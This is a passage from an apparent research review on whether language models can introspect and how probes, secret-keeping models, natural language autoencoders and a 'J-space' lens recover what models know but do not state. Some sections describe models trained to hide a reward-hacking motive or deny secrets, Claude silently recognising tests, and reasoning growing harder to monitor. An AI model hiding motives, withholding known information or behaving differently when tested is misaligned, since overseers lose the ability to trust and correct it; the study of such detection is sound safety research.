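Lindsey's other condition is metacognitive representation. A researcher could stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but until that last word the model would have registered nothing about its own state. Lindsey requires an earlier internal state that represents the thought as a thought. This is a second-order representation, like those in the betting networks that Cleeremans and colleagues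 built.

Lindsey doesn't demonstrate such representations directly, and calls this an important limitation. The indirect method is to ask a question whose answer the impulse can't produce by itself. For example, if the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, an urge to say "love" won't make it say "yes". If it says "yes" when the researcher has interfered and "no" otherwise, it must have registered something about its state, if only that the state was unusual.

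### Detecting a state without representing it

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection. They argue that a correct report doesn't establish second-order computation, even if the report is about something only the model could know.

Their first comparison is with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as positive has to use its hidden states (the activations inside the network), since it has nothing else to compute with, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. So a task is not introspective just because the model needs its hidden states to answer correctly.

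The other comparison concerns tampering. Adding a steering vector to an activation may increase the activation's norm (its overall length). Suppose a network contained a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeded some threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and by a direct causal route, without representing the activations as activations or the tampering as tampering. Singh and colleagues argue that this rule and a genuine self-monitor could give identical reports. The difference between the two is much like that between a thermostat that is only wiring and one that runs a program containing a rule.

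The same argument applies to an improved version of the temperature test. A model computes a probability for every token before the system picks one, and later positions have access to some of that computation. So in principle, a model could track how often the system picked tokens the model had rated unlikely, and say "HIGH" when the total got large enough. Another model would have rated the tokens differently, so the model that wrote the text might well have the advantage that Song and colleagues require. The estimate would still fail Lindsey's internality condition, because it depends on the picked tokens. It might also be only a threshold check, which Singh and colleagues would not count as introspection. So the definitions are not simply ordered by strictness, and a report can meet Song and colleagues' condition without meeting Lindsey's.

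Singh and colleagues explain their standard with an analogy from programming. Ordinary programs use the values stored in memory, but a program with "reflection" can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Better evidence for something similar in a network would be a feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that other processes use as information about the model, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers would also need to be able to separate the feature from its usual cue. They could vary the norm and the tampering independently and see which one the feature tracks. Singh and colleagues found that existing experiments on label prediction and on tampering fall short of this standard.

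They also admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. This is a serious weakness, since without a test it is hard to say what result would satisfy the condition. But the threshold example is convincing, and it shows that accuracy alone can't establish whether a model is introspecting.

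### Philosophical theories of self-knowledge

Philosophers have had much the same debate about people. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", an inner sense that detects mental states somewhat as the eyes detect objects. David Rosenthal argued that people are aware of a mental state by having a higher-order thought about it. Lindsey's metacognitive representation and Singh and colleagues' second-order computation belong to this side of the debate because both require one internal state that is about another.

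Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own attitudes by using the same ability they use to read other minds. On this self-interpretation view, a woman might learn that she likes Thai food by noticing how often she drives across town for it. Carruthers thinks that people can also introspect their inner speech and mental images, which give them evidence about themselves that others lack, but that they still have to interpret this evidence to learn what they believe or want.

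On the transparency view, people learn what they believe by looking at the world. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that when people are asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", they consider world affairs, not the contents of their own mind. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P.

A language model could easily follow Byrne's rule. If someone asks whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can retrieve the capital and put "I believe" in front of the answer. The report is grounded, because it would change if researchers edited the stored fact. The model also doesn't need to reread its earlier output to make the report. But the report translates a state directly into words, which Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation rules out.

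On the self-interpretation and transparency views, self-knowledge may require only inference, whether from one's own behaviour or from facts about the world. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on how people introspect, but their definition matches accounts on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. A model that judges its temperature from its own sentence fits those accounts well. Singh and colleagues agree that the inferential view is easier to satisfy. They dispute the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, which they think terms such as "introspective awareness" suggest. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which theory of human introspection the word "introspection" should refer to.

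According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers of mind would call a process introspective unless it concerns mental states, yields knowledge only of one's own mind, and covers only current or very recent states. Inferring sampling temperature from a sentence fails the second condition, because the same method works on anyone's sentence. Because of the third condition, most philosophers would not expect introspection to reveal lasting traits, such as a tendency to flatter, though studies of language models often treat reports of such traits as a form of introspection.

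### Would people meet the strict conditions?

If Carruthers or Byrne is right, requiring inner scanning would rule out much of what people ordinarily call introspection. For example, someone who looks at the sky and says "I think it's going to rain" would not meet the requirement.

Experiments since Nisbett and Wilson's add to the worry. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one. People noticed only 28% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they sometimes justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. One participant who had picked a dark-haired woman explained, "because I love blondes". Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. He showed the word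 "laugh" to the half of one patient's brain that does not control speech. The patient laughed, but the half that controls speech had not seen the word, so the patient invented a reason.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, think a demanding definition may build in human prejudices about what minds are like, and may not even describe human minds correctly. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour at the time. They don't require the system to represent those states as mental, unlike Singh and colleagues, who ask whether a detector represents a hidden state as a hidden state. A tampering detector might meet Kammerer and Frankish's definition if the rest of the model could use its output, for instance to stop and check an answer.

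The reply that humans also fail at introspection is strong against anyone who demands inner scanning for every kind of self-knowledge, but weaker as a defence of any particular report by a model. The people in the face experiment were confabulating, and a definition of introspection is right to exclude what they did. Sceptics about human introspection also don't deny all special access. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people could know their current sensations and attitudes with near certainty, and doubted only that they knew the causes.

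### Training models to report on themselves

The definitions so far are for judging the reports that models already make, whereas Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, propose to improve the reports. They want to know whether AI systems are conscious or have desires, since these states might matter morally. Self-reports are the main evidence for such states in people, but language models' self-reports are spurious because imitation and developers' rewards shape them.

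Researchers have proposed training a model on questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it wrote a given passage, how accurate it is on a given topic, or how its abilities would change if it had internet access. They would leave some categories of question out of the training and test the model on them. If it did well on categories quite unlike those it was trained on, it might also have learned to answer questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether it has desires.

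A model could do well on the training questions without introspection, by learning facts about language models or by using its own output as evidence. Perez and Long would therefore remove documents that reveal such facts from the training data, and prevent the model from generating many answers on a topic and inferring its competence from them. They would also train a control model on similar questions that don't require introspection, such as questions about the average accuracy on a school mathematics test instead of the model's own accuracy.

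The effect of introspective training would then be an odds ratio. If p is the probability that the trained model says it is conscious, and q is the probability for the control model, the ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

If p is 60% and q is 40%, the ratio is 2.25. Perez and Long would take a ratio above 1 as a sign that introspective evidence weighs in favour of consciousness, and one below 1 as a sign that it weighs against.

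Researchers should not judge a model's self-reports by a single score. The model should give consistent answers to "You're conscious, right?" and "You aren't conscious, right?", and variants of the model should agree with each other. Researchers should also look inside the network for a plausible cause of those reports. A report of pain, for example, would be more credible if it depended on something like the model's prediction that it was about to do badly.

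Comșa and Shanahan worry that the training might produce a "mysterious" introspective faculty, with no way to identify the causal links between its reports and the states they describe. Singh and colleagues raise the related problem that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task and reveal little about a general ability. Testing on unfamiliar categories only partly answers this, because every category in the test must have checkable answers, and questions about consciousness don't have them. Perez and Long also acknowledge that the training might change the states it is supposed to make reportable. A model that began to report desires afterwards might have learned to describe desires it already had, or acquired them in training.

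## How can researchers find knowledge that a model does not state?

To tell whether introspective training reveals a desire or creates one, researchers would need to know what was in the model before that training. The model could not yet report this, so they would have to recover information from its activations and measure how much of it is missing from the model's answers.

Measuring how much a model knows but does not state doesn't show why it leaves that knowledge out. The model may not have been asked. For example, a model that writes "walked" would not normally mention the tense. The information may also be present in the model without any question eliciting it. Or training may have taught the model to withhold it. For example, a model might detect tampering with its activations but have learned to deny having such states.

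The gap may also be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Probing for facts

Early probes looked for properties of sentences, such as their length or syntax. Researchers did much of this work between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) by Barez, Wu and colleagues. Truth is harder to probe for because it depends on the world as well as the sentence. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe for truth without labelling any statement as true. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and searched for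 a direction in activation space that gave the two opposite values.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that work of this kind only hinted at hidden knowledge. A probe that sorts single statements into true and false may be picking up the model's uncertainty, and a model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. They therefore asked whether a model ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question. Take every pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b to a question q, and let S be some method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is

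K = (number of pairs where S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

An external method can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external method.

One of the researchers' questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. "Generate" is the probability that the model produces the answer. "Verify" is the probability that the model responds "True" when it is shown the answer and asked whether it is correct.

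| Answer | Correct? | Generate | Verify | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | Yes | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW Group | No | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | .245 | .028 |
| BMW | No | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | .002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, on separate questions, most of which the model could answer.

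The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The model did not state the answer even when the researchers asked for it directly. But in every case, asking the model to verify an answer revealed more knowledge than its own answers did. For Llama, the probe beat verification by only 14%, compared with 57% for Gemma. Researchers can therefore reach some of the knowledge that seemed unreachable by asking a different question. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and the study tried only three, so a better prompt might narrow the gap further.

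### Checks on probes

Researchers usually run a control task to check that a probe reads a property from the activations and hasn't just learned to predict it. They give words arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The activations can't contain labels invented afterwards, so any success must come from the probe's capacity to learn. If the probe does much better on the real property than on the control task, its accuracy on the property probably comes from information in the activations.

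Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the probe learning the answers itself mainly by using a simple linear classifier and testing it on facts left out of its training data. A classifier that never saw the Volvo B58 in training can't have learned who makes it, but it might have learned general signs of a right answer, such as a maker's name appearing in a product's name.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This method is called amnesic probing. They can also test this by steering the model. If neither intervention changes the model's behaviour, the information is present in the activations but the model may not use it.

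### Models with a secret

These methods are difficult to judge when nobody knows what a model leaves unstated. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, solved this by training a model to play Taboo with a word they knew, giving hints about the word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

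They added two more models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The other obeys an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction says. In tests, all three models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that the researchers had given the same information directly.

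A smaller language model then had to guess each secret from one exchange, with or without help from an extraction method. In the most successful methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. Neither method required looking inside the model. With either one, the smaller model guessed the gender and the encoded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time. Both methods worked less well for the Taboo word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

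Methods that read the activations, such as the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, were less effective but still useful. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each activation down into a few components from a learned dictionary, and people or other models then label those components. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before fine-tuning. Those readings didn't help the guesser, except a little with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from the secret rather than the conversation.

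When someone asks directly for a secret, the model can refuse without representing the secret in its activations. The secret is still stored in the weights, but methods that read activations may not detect it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden knowledge.

The researchers also found that an earlier version of the test was too easy. Its training data had no unrelated conversations, which biased two of the models' activations towards their secrets and made reading those activations unrealistically effective. The final version used ten times as many unrelated examples as examples about the secret. Even so, each model learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and a secret learned over months of ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

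### Turning activations into sentences

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders give researchers a list of words or components to interpret, while Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce a description in English. NLAs are designed to capture whatever an activation contains, unlike the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which picks out concepts the model is poised to put into words.

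Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run some text through the original model and record the activation h at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer, one of the copies, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
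3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z without seeing the original text. It outputs AR(z), its estimate of h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the two:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make scores comparable, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

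The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Without initial training for this task, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would attend to at the end of a text. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point keeps the descriptions readable.

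L does not reward a description for being true. Researchers hope that true descriptions are the easiest way to encode an activation in a few hundred words of English.

### What the audits found

Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" first language well before it replied. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

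Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used NLAs to check whether Claude recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read the NLA descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted Claude as recognising a test if any description mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

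Nobody can check these numbers against what Claude really believed, but steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised the measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. More realistic test prompts also tended to lower it. But in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude had stated openly, because the 50 positions mostly missed the place where Claude said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem right to conclude that the measure is good for comparing situations, but not for judging how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

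Their best evidence that a description can matter to behaviour comes from a test in which Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited these descriptions to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

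In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The NLA helped, but an auditor that fails more than 80% of the time can't show that a model has no hidden motive.

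### Asking questions about activations

A similar tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). For example, a researcher can give it activations from a model playing Taboo and ask for the secret word.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the oracle is trained on questions with known answers. Some are about a system prompt that the oracle isn't given, some are yes-or-no classifications, and some are about the words before or after the activation. NLAs don't need such answers, so they can find things nobody thought to ask about.

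The question can also give the oracle a hint. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could guess "yes" because the question makes that answer plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a refusal to help bypass an electronic lock, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

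### Did the description come from the activation?

A verbalizer's fluent description of an activation could have several sources. The activation may contain enough of the original text for the verbalizer to reconstruct it and answer from that. The verbalizer is also a language model, so the description may draw on its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) tested two earlier methods. LIT trains a verbalizer in much the same way as an activation oracle, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training. The tests used existing benchmarks with questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, but the same model also scored 64% when it read the text without access to the activations. On Ministral,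 reading the text beat both methods. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that a method has found anything inside the target model.

Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people. The verbalizer had never seen these facts, so it could only get them from the activations. When the facts matched what the names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. With invented countries and foods, both methods scored zero on every question.

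They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer rather than the target. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the target should have scored zero, since the target had no information about these people. Instead, the two methods gave "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't include NLAs, but NLAs could have the same problem. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained the documents about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that an ordinary model given the full text would probably do well on the five quantitative tests they used to track training.

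A better test uses information that the model can't report from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions shouldn't have helped if they had only repeated the text.

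This is the best evidence so far that NLAs can recover information a model has but can't report. It isn't conclusive, because the verbalizer might draw inferences that Qwen never made, and its early training used descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test also won't work on every model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so there was less for an NLA to recover.

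The training objective causes another problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. These changes made little difference to the reconstruction. But translating a false claim preserves its meaning, so these tests might miss a code that relies on false claims.

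The descriptions from Claude's NLAs contain many false claims about the text, though these are usually close to its subject. For instance, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a historical source on that dynasty that the text doesn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several positions are also more reliable. More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions better. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 of 500 rounds, descriptions revealed less about a book's period and about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

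Descriptions also rarely explain why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript. When a change affected the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly named the cause only 0.6% of the time.

### Stored information or implicit knowledge?

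Knowledge is implicit only if it guides the model's behaviour and the model can't state it or use it elsewhere. Recovering information from a model's activations doesn't show that either condition is met.

A probe alone shows only that information is stored. In the Volvo case, Gemma's activations contained the right ranking, but it didn't guide the answer, and Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW". Just reading the output of an NLA or activation oracle shows no more than this, and sometimes less, because the information may have come from the verbalizer rather than the activations.

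The secret-keeping models use their secrets, but at least two of them readily state the secret once someone else has begun the sentence. Their knowledge is closer to explicit knowledge that training has stopped them from stating. Changing Claude's plan for the poem also changed the rhyme, which shows that Claude was using the plan. But Claude might well have named its planned rhyme if someone had asked.

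Qwen's information about a writer's native language is the best candidate for implicit knowledge. Qwen did poorly when asked for it in 32 different ways, yet the information probably helps it predict the next word, since people with different first languages make different mistakes in English. Bazzani and Mossing didn't test whether Qwen uses the information. A researcher could test this by changing the native language represented in the activations and checking whether Qwen then predicts different mistakes.

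## Does a model keep the contents it can report apart from the rest?

Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the language of a passage instead of the native language of its writer (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026). Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced an internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

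Gurnee and colleagues think this reflects a general division in the model. On their account, Claude can report, hold in mind and reason with a small set of representations, called the J-space, while a much larger amount of processing goes on without it. If they are right, researchers can measure the difference between explicit and implicit knowledge in the model's activations.

### Global workspace theory

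The experiments are designed around a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace to Bernard Baars. In the 1980s, Baars described the brain as a collection of specialised processors, with separate ones for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a little of what they produce enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it on an unfamiliar problem. Most processing, such as keeping one's balance, never enters the workspace.

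In this theory, conscious access means that information has entered the workspace. The Claude experiments do not address the disputed question of whether access is enough for subjective experience.

The researchers looked for five properties of workspace contents:

- Report. The system can put the content into words on request.
- Directed modulation. It can bring the content to mind, or hold it there, when told to.
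- Internal reasoning. The content serves as an unspoken step on the way to an answer.
- Flexible generalisation. Many different tasks can use the same content.
- Selectivity. Routine processing does without it.

They found the J-space using only the first property, by choosing representations for their effect on words. That property was therefore expected, and only the other four were real tests.

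### The Jacobian lens

To find what a model is poised to say, the researchers measured how small changes in an activation affect its later output. Let hₙ(t) be the residual stream after layer n at position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry the change forward, to this position and to every later one. If δ is small enough, the effect on the final layer at position t′ is roughly proportional to it:

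change in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₙ(t)] δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the response of each number in the final vector to each number in the earlier one. It differs from text to text. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 samples of ordinary text, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

Jₙ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₙ(t)]

To read an activation, they multiply it by Jₙ and then apply the model's own last steps, where norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

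lens(hₙ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₙhₙ))

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₙ leaves the activation unchanged, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the output format.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the tendency to say a word with effects specific to that text. In a question about legs, pushing the model towards the idea of a spider makes "8" more likely. It has no such effect in most other texts, so the average mainly preserves the tendency to say "spider". An older method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, and it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. On one question that required Claude to think of Mars and then of its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from early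 on, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first.

Each token i has its own lens vector vᵢ, the matching row of WJₙ. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a large enough mixture of lens vectors could reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where every c is at least 0 and no more than k of them are above 0

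k is usually 25 or less. The mixture closest to h is the J-space part of h, and the rest of h is the remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It has no neurons of its own, and both parts are stored in the same numbers.

### What reports draw on

In the first experiment, Claude had to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. The word "Soccer" ranked high in the lens readout just before Claude gave it as its answer. The researchers removed the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector and added an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector. Claude then said it had thought of rugby.

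The researchers also tested whether another representation of rugby would work just as well. They computed ordinary steering vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping along the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping along pure lens vectors did so in 88%.

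Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers could have detected the concept in the remainder and written it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values, the remainder had no effect. They found much the same pattern when they inserted a concept and asked Claude whether it noticed anything.

Claude may not report content even when it is available for report. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose an option it had earlier rejected, for example on a question that weighed animal welfare against food prices. The token "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, but in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option anyway.

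### Unspoken steps

Reasoning is a harder test, because the content never appears in the output. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken step changed the answer to match 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

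The researchers repeated the comparison between the two parts of a representation, but this time they built the representation without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same step. The table gives the results for both experiments.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in top five answers | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
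| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, kept out of the J-space | 0% | 6% |

The remainder does more in reasoning than in report, but most of its effect still passes through the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a rival explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris directly, without going through France as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely because in Claude, swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping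 the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. In Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts, so that model may answer some questions in one step even though they appear to need two.

Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out any steps. In the lens output, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is correct for tripling. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, which receives only the result. A model in this position could report that it had reached 21 without being able to report how. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by the same group in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually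 added them.

The researchers tested flexible generalisation by applying the same swap to many questions. After they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, nearly all the swaps between countries worked (42 of 48), but none of those between number words did. These results give mixed support to the claim that the representations are general-purpose. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or whether the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

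### Using a fact without naming it

The experiments that most closely match the divide between implicit and explicit knowledge kept the text the same and changed only the question. In one, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens readout anywhere in the passage. When asked beforehand what part of speech the next word would be, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. As with tense, the name of the category entered the J-space only when the task required it.

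If the label is absent, the information must be elsewhere. The researchers trained a probe for tense and removed its J-space component, so it could detect only information outside the J-space. Real past-tense sentences shifted the probe's output by about six standard deviations, while "past" still ranked far down in the lens results.

They also produced the opposite pattern by showing Claude a piece of JavaScript and telling it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but the reading from a probe for real Python code, again without its J-space component, hardly changed. Claude could entertain the idea that the code was Python without confusing this with what it had read. Dienes and Perner thought a child needs this ability to pretend that a banana is a telephone.

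A character-counting task shows that Claude can use a fact without it appearing in the lens, and can also report that fact when asked. When Claude continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters to know where to break each line. It broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the line ended. When asked how many characters the line had, Claude answered "46", numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S".

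The last question is the most informative because it tests both halves of the definition of explicit knowledge. Claude can state the count and use it for a task unrelated to line breaks. During ordinary writing, the count guides one decision and is available for nothing else, as far as the lens can detect. This fits Cleeremans's view that knowledge is implicit only at a given time.

The results on Spanish passages complicate this picture. The researchers gave Claude four kinds of task on eight passages: naming the language, drawing a conclusion from it, continuing the text, and noticing a sentence in another language. The swap to "French" changed Claude's answers on the first two almost every time. For example, when asked for a well-known author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The other two tasks were largely unaffected, and Claude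 still noticed a French sentence among the Spanish ones. But the name of the language was in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks. So a model can have a fact available to report while using another copy of it for routine work. The researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, so Claude could still draw on the Spanish text.

### What Claude can do without its J-space

If the J-space serves flexible thinking, removing its contents should damage some abilities and spare others. To test this, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They left in the components for any token Claude was about to say, because removing those would simply have stopped it from answering.

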